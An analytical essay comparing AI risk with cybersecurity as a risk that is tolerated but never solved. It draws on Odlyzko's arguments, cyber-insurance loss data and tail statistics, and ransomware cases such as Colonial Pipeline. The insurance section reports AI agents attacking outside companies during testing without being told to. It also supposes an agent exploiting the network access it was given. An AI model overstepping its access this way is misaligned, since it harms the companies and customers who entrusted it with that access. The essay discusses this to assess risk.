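# Cybersecurity as an unsolved but tolerated risk, and whether AI risk could settle into the same state

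## Tolerating a risk that is never solved

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from theft, spying and disruption. Engineers have worked on it for more than half a century without solving it. Criminals break into companies every day, governments spy on each other, and firms keep paying for defences that sometimes fail. Most people still bank, shop and work online without giving it much thought. It is an open question whether the risks of artificial intelligence could settle into the same state, always present but never catastrophic.

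OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) suggests that AI risk might be reduced to a tolerable level, as cybersecurity risk was. It recalls that no single policy or company protected the early internet. A whole field grew up to do it, with encryption protocols, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams. OpenAI wrote that this field "didn't eliminate risk" but reduced it to "a level society could live with", and that AI will need "something analogous". The company did not offer this as a complete answer. It also described the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic, and wrote that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them.

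A vulnerability is a flaw in software, an exploit is a working way to abuse that flaw, and a patch is the update that removes it. In January 2003, SQL Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), spread through a vulnerability in Microsoft's software. Jason Healey, now a researcher at Columbia University, was then on the security team of an investment bank. Healey (2026) writes in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that the bank disconnected from the internet for a week while staff installed the patch.

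An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without any malice, as when a system rewarded for closing customer complaints might learn to close them without reading them.

### Why the digital catastrophe did not arrive

OpenAI claims in its comparison that the field of cybersecurity brought the risk down. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who once broke cryptographic schemes, has argued for a different explanation for two decades. His best-known statement of it is the essay "Cybersecurity is not very important" (2019), whose introduction was reprinted on the blog barnoldlaw (2019). Specialists, including Odlyzko, had complained when the "bean counters", meaning accountants and managers, declined to pay for thorough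 security. He now concedes that the bean counters were right, because the problems "have simply not been all that serious".

The longer excerpts in Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019) give Odlyzko's reasoning. He thinks security specialists were wrong to claim that engineers would build truly secure systems if given enough money and control, and that a "digital Pearl Harbor" would follow if they were not. Engineers still do not know how to build a secure system of any real complexity, and some flaws are so deep in processor designs that everyone will have to live with them for years. He can find no cyber disaster that hurt a large population anywhere near as badly as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017. Most of the prominent computing failures came from ordinary bugs and operators' mistakes. He also observes that organisations left simple tools for strengthening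 security unused for decades, and nothing terrible happened.

They go unused partly because people do not much want secure systems. *Economics, psychology, and sociology of security* (Odlyzko, 2003) gives the example of secretaries who forge their bosses' signatures. Good secretaries know when this is safe, and it keeps work moving. A system that made forgery impossible would be a nuisance, and Odlyzko reports anecdotal evidence that managers in paperless offices give their secretaries their passwords instead. Accountants also worried that a secure digital time-stamp would stop them backdating documents. *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (Odlyzko, 2010) goes further, claiming that people cannot build secure systems and could not live with them if they did.

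He uses the fax machine to explain why makeshift defences were enough. In the 1980s, while cryptographers were working on secure digital signatures, businesses took up the fax, even though anybody can paste a signature from another document into one. Those businesses came to little harm. A forged fax seldom does serious damage alone, because phone records, paper trails, meetings and bank transfers surround it and can expose the forgery, and an unexpectedly large payment attracts scrutiny. People also do not use a fax as the final contract for a house.

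Odlyzko's second mechanism is delay. Computers make actions cheaper, faster and more widespread, for attackers as for everyone else, and society slows them down with what he calls "speed bumps". His model case is an electronic voting machine that also prints a paper record. Both the machine and paper ballots are insecure, but auditors can check one against the other afterwards. His third mechanism is the attackers' own limitations. They are mostly after money, have limited resources and make mistakes, and a large theft needs accomplices to launder the proceeds, any of whom may also make mistakes.

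According to the 2010 paper, all this depends on cyberspace not being a separate world. If it were one, and everything in it followed from mathematical relationships, a single stolen password could "wreak unlimited havoc". Harm stays limited because online actions have to pass through offices, courts, banks and other people before they have much effect. If Odlyzko is right, building a security field for AI would not by itself reproduce the result OpenAI wants, because the surrounding institutions did much to limit the harm from cyberattacks and would have to do the same for AI.

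The computer scientist Richard Lipton was not fully persuaded by the argument. He described one of Odlyzko's talks in *Breaking All the Security Rules* (2010), a post on his blog, Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP. He repeated the claim that cybercrime cost banks about as much as ordinary bank robbery, but he also noted that, four days before he wrote, an error had wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. This happened without an attacker, in a system that ran very fast and had few people positioned to intervene, which is roughly where Odlyzko's own theory would place the danger.

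### Two replies, and the argument in 2026

The security writer Bruce Schneier answered the essay within days in Schneier on Security's *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* (2019). He accepted the record but doubted that it would last. Once computers can act physically and on their own, he wrote, security changes from a matter of data to "a matter of life and death". This bears on the condition in Odlyzko's 2010 paper, because the more a computer can do directly, the fewer people stand between a break-in and its consequences.

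Healey disputes more of the history. By the best estimates he knows of, the worms of 1999 to 2004 cost over $250 billion in today's money, and one of them, Slammer, scanned more than 90 per cent of the internet in under ten minutes. He also argues that society did more than muddle through. Under pressure from customers and policymakers, Microsoft stopped developing new Windows features for two months and retrained some 8,500 employees to write safer software, and a professional defence industry grew up alongside. This account is much closer to OpenAI's, and it is hard to reconcile with Odlyzko's statement that no fundamental re-engineering took place. Still, a good part of Odlyzko's case holds. The worms were frequent and expensive, serious flaws kept turning up after Microsoft's effort, and Healey's bank was back online after a week.

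Much of Odlyzko's picture still fits, as organisations know what to do but do it slowly. In the summer of 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned about AI models that can break into networks on their own. Schneier observed in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that professionals had been making the agencies' recommendations for years, some of them since a Senate hearing in 1998. The agencies conceded that the advice was old.

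His assumptions about attackers have aged worse. In an interview with Communications of the ACM after the essay came out, he said that only sophisticated, well-resourced adversaries with ample time to prepare could launch massive attacks. Schneier writes in his 2026 essay that AI lets people with no training do what once took experts, and that these people have not absorbed the norms that usually come with expertise.

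In 2010, Odlyzko had also taken comfort from weaknesses that had long been known in principle but that no one exploited. Healey says the average time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first confirmed use has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years, while organisations take 243 days on average to patch. In a September post among Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "AI"* (2026), Schneier says one reason is that AI systems can work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, so publishing a patch also helps attackers.

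AI also weakens the bean counters' reasoning. Many organisations spent little on security because they assumed that attackers had no reason to bother with them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI changes the economics of each additional attack, so these organisations will face more attackers, more often. This does not settle whether attackers or defenders will gain in the end. Schneier thinks the recent surge in discovered vulnerabilities shows AI helping defenders more than attackers. He expects the count to rise and then fall as the flaws run out, but does not claim to know how high it will go or how long that will take.

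### What counts as a steady state

"Steady state" here means the lasting condition Odlyzko describes, in which attacks keep succeeding, defence keeps costing money, and total harm stays at a level society accepts. Three tests identify it.

1. Attacks keep succeeding, so the risk has not gone away.
2. Defence is a permanent cost, because attackers adapt and last year's protection wears out.
3. Harm per incident is limited, so that each failure leaves society able to carry on and respond.

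Computer security plainly passes the first two. The third is harder to judge because all the evidence for it comes from the past. Losses may have a heavy tail, meaning that a few rare events account for much of the total. If so, a long run of bearable years is weak evidence of how bad the worst one could be. Odlyzko thinks one or more "digital Pearl Harbors" will almost surely come, but he expects them to resemble the physical disasters that countries already survive. Some people who worry about AI reject that expectation for AI because they think a first serious failure might leave nobody able to try again.

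Societies tolerate some risks because they are small, as a household does with the occasional stolen parcel, and others because nobody can remove them, as people in earthquake zones do. The difference matters when a risk grows. A household that loses a parcel every week can change how it receives deliveries, but a city on a fault line can only build stronger houses or move.

Road traffic, Odlyzko's favourite comparison, falls between the two. From 1980 to 2000 American driving grew by 80 per cent, while annual deaths fell only from 50,000 to 42,000. Americans never voted to accept that many deaths, and they could reduce the number. They tolerate it because they don't want drastically lower speed limits or devices that constantly test drivers for sobriety, and because each crash kills only a few people and does not threaten the country as a whole.

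Odlyzko gives both reasons for tolerating cyber risk, arguing that the harm has been modest and that engineers could not remove the risk anyway. Only the first supports the title of his essay, because a very dangerous risk could also be impossible to remove.

In *What Will It Take?*, an essay written in 2021 and published on Schneier on Security in 2023, Schneier grants that even spectacular breaches leave 99.9 per cent of Americans untouched, which is why voters do not care. But he argues that "our vulnerability is a choice", because secure systems existed decades ago and lost out in a market that did not reward security. He admits that nobody yet has the technology for a truly secure internet, and wants a research effort on the scale of the internet to find out whether one is possible. If he is right, computer insecurity is partly a choice that people could change.

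AI developers may never be able to guarantee that a system is free of unintended aims. That would make the risk permanent, but it would not by itself make it bearable, and meeting the third test would still require separate evidence.

### Seven limits on harm

A limit on harm is anything that stops a successful attack from doing much more damage. Odlyzko doesn't organize these limits into a list, but sorting his explanations by mechanism gives most of the following seven. The fourth, for instance, underlies the advice in his slides *Cybersecurity and its limitations* to weigh diversity against monoculture and to keep systems in separate compartments. He mostly takes the seventh for granted.

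- Motive: most attackers gain by leaving victims and the wider economy working. A racketeer does not burn down the shop that pays him every month.
- Cost: serious attacks need scarce skilled people and time. Most bicycles survive behind a mediocre lock because few passers-by carry bolt cutters.
- Punishment: attackers are people or states that others can arrest, sanction or strike back at. Drivers slow down where they expect a police car.
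- Independence: organisations mostly fail separately, not all at once. When one family's heating breaks in January, the neighbours can take them in.
- Recovery: victims can restore their systems from backups, by hand or with outside help. Someone who loses a house key calls a locksmith and sleeps at home that night.
- Restricted exposure: operators keep the most dangerous functions off the network, or make them wait for a person's approval. A pharmacist locks the morphine in a cabinet and leaves the cough sweets by the till.
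- Trusted defenders: the people and tools doing the defending are not on the attacker's side. A night watchman protects a warehouse only while he is not working for the thieves.

Motive, cost and punishment are facts about the attacker, so they are the first limits to become doubtful when the attacker is an AI system. A misaligned AI may not need a working economy, and it is unclear what arresting one would mean. Independence, recovery and restricted exposure depend on the victims' own arrangements, so organisations can strengthen all three whoever is attacking. The seventh limit, trusted defenders, used to be the least interesting, but that is changing. The Five Eyes agencies now urge organisations to use AI throughout their defences, and Healey expects much of the world to end up relying on a handful of American or Chinese companies to provide it. This limit would then depend on whether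 the defending AI systems have aims that nobody intended.

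## Cyber insurance and the size of losses

The hardest of the three tests for a steady state is whether each incident does limited harm. Part of that harm is financial, and insurers have to estimate it to set their prices. A cyber insurer collects a premium every year and covers the losses when a customer's systems fail or someone breaks into them, so it could go out of business if it badly underestimates how large losses can get. Insurers' prices and claims records are therefore a useful check on Odlyzko's statement that the harm has been modest.

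### What a policy pays for

According to Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026), a typical policy covers non-physical damage from attacks and from accidents such as faulty software. (Munich Re is a German reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers.) The policy pays for repairs, lawyers, public relations, ransoms, and the income a firm loses while its systems are down. It usually also covers the firm's liability to outsiders, such as customers whose data leaked. The firm bears the first part of any loss, the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a fixed limit.

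The *2026 Breach Impact Study*, by the telecoms company Verizon, draws on 69,683 American claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Response and recovery costs appear in almost 70 per cent of claims but make up only about 29 per cent of losses. Lost business appears in about one claim in ten and makes up 22 per cent of losses.

The cyber insurance market is small, bringing in less than 1 per cent of the world's property and casualty premiums. Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) puts worldwide cyber premiums at nearly $15 billion in 2025 and forecasts around $28 billion by 2030. Munich Re had earlier forecast $16.3 billion for 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). GlobalData, a research firm, expects $16.6 billion in 2026 and $18.3 billion in 2027 (Reuters, November 2026). Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* estimates $16.4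 billion for 2026 and $17.1 billion for 2027.

That does not show that the losses are small, because most of the risk is uninsured, as Munich Re itself says. Prices are better evidence. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* reports that insurance rates have fallen for several quarters in a row under heavy competition, while the business remains broadly profitable. Insurers would not compete so hard for this business if they expected ruinous claims. They could be wrong, and S&P warns that the market may be underpricing the risk. Every policy also has a limit, so the profits show only that insurers can bear losses up to those limits.

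In *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), RAND's Sasha Romanosky put the cost of a typical breach at about $200,000, roughly a typical company's annual security budget. But companies pay for security every year and suffer breaches only occasionally. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the Cyentia Institute, a firm that analyses loss data, puts a typical organisation's chance of a significant incident at 9.3 per cent a year. The estimate is deliberately cautious because it covers only organisations already in Cyentia's incident records. Although the two figures are nine years apart, together they suggest that the typical firm spends about ten times as much on security as it would expect to lose to typical breaches. Some of that spending presumably keeps breaches from being more common.

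### Why the trillions are unreliable

Munich Re gives a much larger figure, writing that cybercrime will cost the world $14 trillion in 2028, but it doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. Araullo (2026), in *Cyber re/insurance market hits new high as AI risks reshape coverage*, traces it to Statista, a data company. For comparison, Munich Re puts losses from all natural hazards in 2025 at $224 billion, less than a sixtieth as much.

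Estimates of this kind often multiply an average cost per incident by a number of incidents, and the average is the weak part. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the average breach cost in IBM's yearly survey as $4.99 million in 2026, based on 602 breached organisations (IBM, 2026). Half of the paid claims in Verizon's data cost less than $83,000. Verizon says that a few enormous claims would pull its own average up to seven figures too, and it refuses to publish that average so that the number will not spread on social media. Multiplying the IBM average by a count of ordinary small incidents overstates the cost about sixtyfold.

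Estimates based on the number of stolen records are no more reliable. Cyentia Institute's *Exaggeration per record* calculates a 37 per cent chance that such an estimate is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Weak estimates also spread by repetition. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects 93 published estimates for 24 "cyber catastrophes" since 1998, meaning attacks on many victims that cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Ten of these events have only one estimate or several identical ones, and many of the numbers come from popular list articles that name no source. One estimate is an off-the-cuff remark that Johansmeyer himself made at an insurance conference.

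He still prefers a messy record to none. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* gives his total for 1998 to 2024 as $326.4 billion, or about $13 billion an event. He writes in War on the Rocks that natural disasters cost $318 billion in 2024 alone. The cyber total is uncertain, since one of the two articles puts the same four recent events at $5.7 billion and the other at $8–10 billion. It also leaves out everyday crime and large attacks on a single victim.

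Even a generous allowance for those omissions leaves the total far below $14 trillion. Cyentia counts about 3,000 publicly known incidents a quarter, and the mean recorded loss is $14 million, which together give $168 billion a year. This calculation uses the same crude method and probably overestimates the losses from these incidents. Unreported crime would have to cost about eighty times that amount to make up the difference.

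### What the loss records show

Romanosky studied 12,000 incidents that the data firm Advisen compiled, Insurance Journal (2016) reported. He found that a typical incident cost under $200,000, or 0.4 per cent of the victim's annual revenue, and compared this with what companies lose to bad debts and fraud. He concluded that cyber risks "often aren't as big a deal as we think". Schneier argues in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

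This is the bean counters' argument with data behind it, and it depends on using the typical loss. Cyentia's study uses a later version of the same collection, with over 150,000 incidents. Among those from 2015 to 2024 with a recorded loss, the median was $603,000, the mean was $14 million, and one incident in twenty cost more than $32 million. If a firm has a 9.3 per cent chance of an incident each year, multiplying that chance by the median loss gives a yearly cost of $56,000, which hardly justifies a $200,000 security budget, while using the mean gives $1.3 million, which makes the same budget look like a bargain.

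The larger estimate is too high for most firms, because big companies pull up the mean and most incidents in the collection have no recorded loss at all. One recorded loss in twenty exceeds $9.1 million among firms with revenue under $100 million, and $266 million among firms with revenue above $10 billion. Small firms can still suffer badly. Cyentia finds that in the worst 5 per cent of cases, the loss exceeds the victim's annual revenue. A loss that large may put the company out of business, but it doesn't stop society from functioning.

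Insurance claims are a second source of data on losses, but they are also incomplete. Verizon counts only losses that a policy covers. It adds the deductible back in, but it excludes claims on which the insurer paid nothing, and where a payment was capped, it records the payment rather than the larger loss. Companies often stack several policies, and Verizon may see only some of them. Court cases take years, and 60 per cent of the 2025 claims were still open when Verizon did the analysis. A spy who copies a firm's designs without disrupting its computers may never cause a claim.

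Loss estimates also depend on how researchers find incidents. When Cyentia took its 2024 cases from news coverage instead of its usual records, the median loss rose from $950,000 to $28.5 million, because journalists write about big breaches.

### Lognormal or power law

Analysts disagree about whether the largest losses follow a lognormal distribution or a power law. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Large losses occur, but each further tenfold increase in size makes them rarer by a larger factor than the last. In a power law, that factor stays the same. The two curves are similar across the ordinary range of losses but differ enormously for the largest ones, where there are few events to compare them with.

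Most of Cyentia's figures fit a lognormal distribution fairly well. A lognormal with the same median and one-in-twenty loss as the data has a mean of about $11 million, not far below the recorded $14 million. The fit is worse for larger losses. In Verizon's data, one claim in ten exceeds $920,000 and one in forty exceeds $5 million, but a lognormal with the same median and one-in-ten loss would put the one-in-forty loss at only $3.3 million.

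An earlier Cyentia study, summarised by Cybersecurity Dive, looked at 103 of the largest incidents since 2015. About 28 per cent cost more than $100 million and 5 per cent cost more than $1 billion, so losses above $1 billion were between five and six times rarer than losses above $100 million. The lognormal curve above would make them about sixteen times rarer. It would predict about two losses above $1 billion in this group, but there were five (at Facebook, Experian, Equifax, Merck and FedEx). Five cases are too few to settle the shape of the curve, but they are some evidence against the lognormal.

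*Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) makes the clearest case for a power law. It studied 956 thefts or leaks of personal data between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States. Those involving more than about 70,000 identities followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1. A stretched exponential, a more flexible curve that includes the power law as a limiting case, did not fit these events any better. The shape of the distribution was the same over time and across businesses, schools, governments and hospitals.

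An exponent below 1 means that the average loss per event is mathematically infinite. In practice, the average of any real list of events never settles, because it keeps jumping as larger events arrive.

But Maillart and Sornette counted identities, so their result does not by itself show that financial losses have an infinite average. Cyentia finds that bigger breaches cost more, but not in proportion to their size. If cost grew with the square root of the number of records, for example, an exponent of 0.7 for records would become 1.4 for dollars, and the average would be finite. The dollar figures from Cyentia's largest incidents and Verizon's top claims imply exponents of about 0.75 and 0.8 over the ranges they cover, although a lognormal curve can look similar over a short range.

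### How large the worst incident could be

Suppose that m is the smallest loss worth counting, and that the chance of a loss above x follows the power law

P(loss above x) = (m/x)^a

The exponent a sets how fast large losses become rare. If a is 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare. If a is 1.5, it is about 32 times as rare.

Among n incidents, the expected number with losses above x is n × (m/x)^a. The typical largest loss is roughly the size at which this number equals one, so that one incident in the whole collection should reach it. Solving for x gives

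largest loss ≈ m × n^(1/a)

With m at $100,000, the formula produces these figures.

| Exponent a | Largest of 10,000 incidents | Largest of 1,000,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $46 million | $1 billion |
| 1.2 | $215 million | $10 billion |
| 1 | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| 0.7 | $52 billion | $37 trillion |

These are typical values, and the worst incident can be much larger. It has about a 3 per cent chance of being more than ten times its typical size when a is 1.5, and almost a 10 per cent chance when a is 1.

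The worst incident's share of the total also changes with a. When a is 1.5, the average loss is $300,000, so a million incidents cost about $300 billion, and the worst accounts for a third of one per cent of that. When a is 0.7, the total is on average only about 3.3 times the largest loss, however many incidents there are.

If a is near 1, losses are "limited per incident" only for ordinary incidents. A society whose worst loss in ten thousand incidents was $1 billion could expect a $10 billion loss after about ninety thousand more, even if attackers became no more capable. Its past losses could therefore lead it to underestimate how bad incidents can get. The same arithmetic applies when attacks become more frequent, which insurers report is now happening. Ten times as many incidents would make the typical worst one ten times as large if a is 1, and less than five times as large if a is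 1.5.

The bottom row of the table cannot be right, because a computer failure that destroyed a third of the world's annual output would also change the rest of the curve. The power law must bend somewhere, and Maillart and Sornette found one place where it does. The largest losses of records grow slightly faster than in proportion to the victim's size, and an organisation cannot lose more records than it holds. In Cyentia's dollar figures, the largest losses also grow with the size of the firm, but less than in proportion. The victim's size therefore limits the loss, provided that victims fail separately. This condition is called independence, and the mathematics depends heavily on it.

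Incidents that pass through a shared supplier do not have that ceiling. In Verizon's data, attacks and outages in the software supply chain make up only 2 per cent of claims, but one in forty of them cost more than $100 million. Those amounts are capped by policy limits, so the real losses were larger. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* reports a median loss of $90 million for the most extreme incidents with several victims, compared with $47 million for its 103 largest incidents.

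Sharing a supplier can also make ordinary incidents cheaper. *The drivers of cyber risk*, a study of more than 100,000 events, found that firms using cloud services had lower costs from cyber incidents, especially small ones, but warned that dependence on a few cloud providers is likely to raise the risk of extreme incidents. Moving to the cloud may therefore be sensible for a firm while slightly increasing the risk it shares with everyone else.

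### War, shared failures and the state

Insurance works when customers don't all suffer losses at the same time. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will rarely see more than 130, so a pool of $150 million is ample. If the firms all depend on one supplier and lose money only when it fails, the expected loss is still $100 million a year, but it comes from a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion. The same pool would cover only 1.5 per cent of that loss.

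Insurers exclude war, and try to exclude failures of shared infrastructure, because such events could hit thousands of customers at once. In its study of the largest incidents, the Cyentia Institute attributed one in five of them, and 43 per cent of the money lost, to actors with links to a state. The war exclusion is hard to apply because someone has to establish who was behind an attack before anyone knows whether the policy pays. The exclusions also make a calm insurance market less reassuring, because they leave out some of the events most likely to push harm past any limit.

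Johansmeyer describes two studies for Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace, that estimated the cost of hypothetical cyberattacks. The 2015 study estimated that an attack that blacked out the northeastern United States would cost between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. The 2023 study estimated that a broad attack on the global financial system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, more than 200 times the premiums that all cyber insurers collected in 2025.

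Johansmeyer doubts both because they extrapolate far from limited historical data. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* reports that estimates for extreme events can vary tenfold depending on the assumptions, including those about recovery. The scenarios are better read as descriptions of what would have to go wrong at once than as forecasts.

Some insurers and officials have proposed a government backstop for losses on this scale. Private insurers would pay up to some threshold and the state would cover most of the losses above it, much as the United States has done for terrorism since 2002. The main argument in favour is that a government can borrow enough to spread the losses from one terrible year over decades, which no insurer can. The main argument against is that taxpayer cover would give firms and insurers less reason to avoid depending on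 the same few suppliers. A backstop also helps only while the government and the banking system still work, so it would help least after an attack like the one in the 2023 scenario.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Insured cyber losses at large companies fell in the first half of 2025, according to an analysis by the insurer Allianz Commercial of around 300 claims it received in that period (IT-Online, 2025). The number of claims was about the same as a year earlier, but their severity fell by more than half and large claims were about 30 per cent rarer. Allianz attributes most of the improvement to companies' investment in detecting and stopping attacks early. It says a ransomware attack, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, can cost a thousand times more if the attackers succeed in stealing and encrypting data than if the victim catches it at the start.

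This is good evidence that large firms can do more to limit the harm they suffer, but it covers only six months and one insurer's customers, and Allianz also saw attackers turning to smaller firms. Verizon's data on claims suggest that losses have grown over a longer period. The median cost of a claim rose by 80 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while American consumer prices rose by about 23 per cent.

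By the autumn of 2026 cyber incidents had become more frequent. Reuters wrote in November that clients of the insurance broker Marsh had reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, against 48 in the last two weeks of May. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the United States and Canada, thought attackers' use of AI could account for a significant number of them. She also blamed clients' slowness in containing attacks.

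The jump is too large to be random variation between two otherwise similar fortnights, but the fortnights may have differed. One breach at a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports at once, and Allianz expects claims to rise towards the end of every year, although only from late November. Marsh's count also has no dollar figures, so it shows that attacks are reaching more clients but not that individual attacks do more damage.

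That agrees with what several insurers expect from AI. Munich Re thinks AI agents will affect the frequency of attacks more than their severity in the near term. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, sees early signs of the same pattern, with small additions to routine losses and no systemic events, according to Help Net Security's *What insurers expect from cyber risk in 2026*. Allianz is more cautious about its own figures. IT-Online reported in 2026 that AI would not yet rank among the top twenty causes of loss in Allianz's claims, but the insurer thinks the true figure is higher because claims handlers often cannot tell that AI was involved and file the loss under an older heading. Even under the optimistic forecast, the risk of extreme losses remains, because more frequent attacks make a larger worst case more likely.

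Insurers are also rewriting policies, after AI developers disclosed that agents had attacked outside companies during testing without being told to. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that most policies assume a specific security event, such as a hacker breaking in or an employee using a stolen password. But a company might give an agent access to its network to fix vulnerabilities, and the agent might instead exploit one and expose customers' data. The company would then suffer a loss with no conventional attacker, and perhaps no unauthorised access at first.

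So far, insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley have mostly clarified their wording rather than adding exclusions. QBE treats AI as amplifying existing cyber risks and will pay if an AI failure leads to an ordinary cyber incident. Some underwriters, however, are discussing an exclusion for events in which a single AI model contributes to losses at many organisations at once. Allianz sees the same danger, because companies in almost every industry now build on the same few language models and data centres.

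## Colonial Pipeline and Volt Typhoon: attackers who hold back

Most cyber losses stay small enough to insure, partly because many attackers choose to do less damage than they could. Two of the seven limits, motive and punishment, concern that choice. *Cyber Threat Overview 2025* (2026), from France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, sorts attackers' motives into extortion, espionage and destabilisation. An extortionist needs a victim who can still pay, and a spy needs to go unnoticed. An attacker who wants to destabilise a country has neither of these reasons to hold back.

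### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries about 2.5 million barrels of fuel a day from Texas to New Jersey, nearly half of what the American East Coast uses. Before dawn on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a control-room computer. A criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted part of the company's business network, which according to press reports included the billing system, and had copied about 100 gigabytes of data.

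As far as anyone has established, the attackers never reached the systems that run the pumps and valves. Colonial itself shut down the pipeline a little over an hour after finding the ransom note. Joseph Blount, then its chief executive, told the Senate that he wanted to keep the malware from spreading to those systems. CNN reported that the company was worried it could not work out how much to bill its customers. Both may be true. The pipeline was down for five days. Drivers who feared a shortage caused one by buying extra fuel, and more than 10,000 filling stations ran dry.

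Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The gang sent a decryption tool, but Bloomberg reported that it was so slow that the company also relied on its own backups.

On 10 May DarkSide wrote on its website that its goal was "to make money" and that it did not want to create problems for society. It promised to check the targets of its affiliates, the partners who rented its software, carried out the break-ins and kept most of the proceeds. With the American government after it, the gang had an obvious reason to write this, but its later actions fit the statement fairly well. President Biden said the attackers were in Russia and that the United States would disrupt them. Within a week DarkSide told its affiliates that it had lost control of its servers and some of its money, and was closing because of American pressure. Large Russian-language crime forums banned advertisements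 for ransomware. Nobody publicly claimed to have taken the servers, and some researchers suspected the gang of staging its exit to keep its affiliates' money.

On 7 June the Justice Department announced that it had seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin, or 85 per cent. The price of bitcoin had fallen, so the seized coins were worth only about $2.3 million.

Researchers soon concluded that some of the same people had returned as BlackMatter, a gang whose website listed hospitals, power plants and pipelines as targets it would not attack. In September 2021 it attacked an Iowa grain cooperative and rejected the cooperative's argument that the food supply was critical infrastructure too. The pressure after Colonial had probably changed whom these criminals were willing to attack, but they still decided for themselves which targets were off limits.

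Arresting them depended on Russia. In January 2022 Russian police detained 14 alleged members of another gang, REvil, and an American official said one of them was responsible for the Colonial attack. Russia's cooperation largely ended after it invaded Ukraine six weeks later.

### What a ransom buys

DarkSide's claim that it only wanted money makes sense as a business position. A victim compares the price of the key with the cost of managing without it. Suppose that R is the cost of recovering without the key, D is the cost of recovering with it, and p is the chance that the gang hands over a key that works. Refusing costs R. Paying a ransom X costs, on average, X + pD + (1 − p)R. Paying is therefore cheaper only when

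X < p × (R − D)

Suppose a manufacturer would lose $10 million rebuilding its systems alone and $2 million with the gang's decryption key. If the gang keeps its word nine times in ten, the manufacturer should pay at most $7.2 million. If the gang keeps its word half the time, the limit is $4 million, and if it never does, the manufacturer should pay nothing. If good backups cut the cost of recovering alone to $3 million, the manufacturer should pay even the reliable gang no more than $900,000.

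The gang therefore has two reasons to hold back. First, it cannot collect more than the victim can raise, so bankrupting the manufacturer would be a mistake. Second, it earns more if victims trust it. Handing over a key costs almost nothing, while cheating lowers p for every later victim who hears about it. If the gang expects fifty more victims like this one, a fall in p from 0.9 to 0.5 would cost it $160 million.

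Gangs now usually steal data as well and charge for not publishing it. This second promise is much weaker, because a victim can test a key on a sample file before paying but cannot check that a criminal has deleted every copy of the data.

The calculation also leaves out everyone except the gang and the victim. Colonial's ransom was less than $2 per barrel of the pipeline's daily volume, and the drivers queuing for petrol had no part in the negotiation. Their trouble mattered to DarkSide only because it brought in the American government. A gang's desire for payment helps protect the victim who pays, but bystanders depend mostly on the threat of punishment.

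### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, a unit of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, handles about 15 billion transactions a year between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. Attackers encrypted its systems on 21 February 2024, and UnitedHealth disconnected them to stop the damage spreading. More than two weeks later, doctors were borrowing money to pay their staff, according to a news report quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals, and 74 per cent reported direct effects on patient care. UnitedHealth later estimated that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024 and that the attackers may have taken the data of about 190 million people.

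The attackers were affiliates of BlackCat. The FBI had linked the gang's developers and money launderers to DarkSide. UnitedHealth paid $22 million, and its chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that he had made the payment to protect patients' data. BlackCat's operators then kept the whole sum, put a fake police notice on their website and disappeared. An affiliate complained that he had received nothing and said he still held the data. In April a second group, RansomHub, demanded another payment and published some of the files. Despite the payment, UnitedHealth had to rebuild much of the system.

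Keeping the whole ransom was worth five to ten times the operator's usual cut, which was roughly between a tenth and a fifth. Ransomware gangs normally have to protect their reputation, but one that is about to close does not. The gang's credibility also hardly mattered to the victim, because the ransom was 0.7 per cent of what the attack cost UnitedHealth in 2024. A company facing losses on that scale can sensibly pay even if it thinks the payment has only a small chance of helping.

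Punishment may have made this attack more likely. In December 2023 the FBI seized BlackCat's websites and gave hundreds of victims a way to recover their files. The gang kept operating, and its administrator responded by lifting its ban on attacking hospitals. American agencies later said this was probably why health care became its most frequent target. The evidence is only suggestive, because the gang might have lifted the ban anyway, and Change was an attractive target with or without it.

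Recovery efforts did more to limit the harm than the attackers did. UnitedHealth lent almost $9 billion to hospitals and practices that were waiting to be paid.

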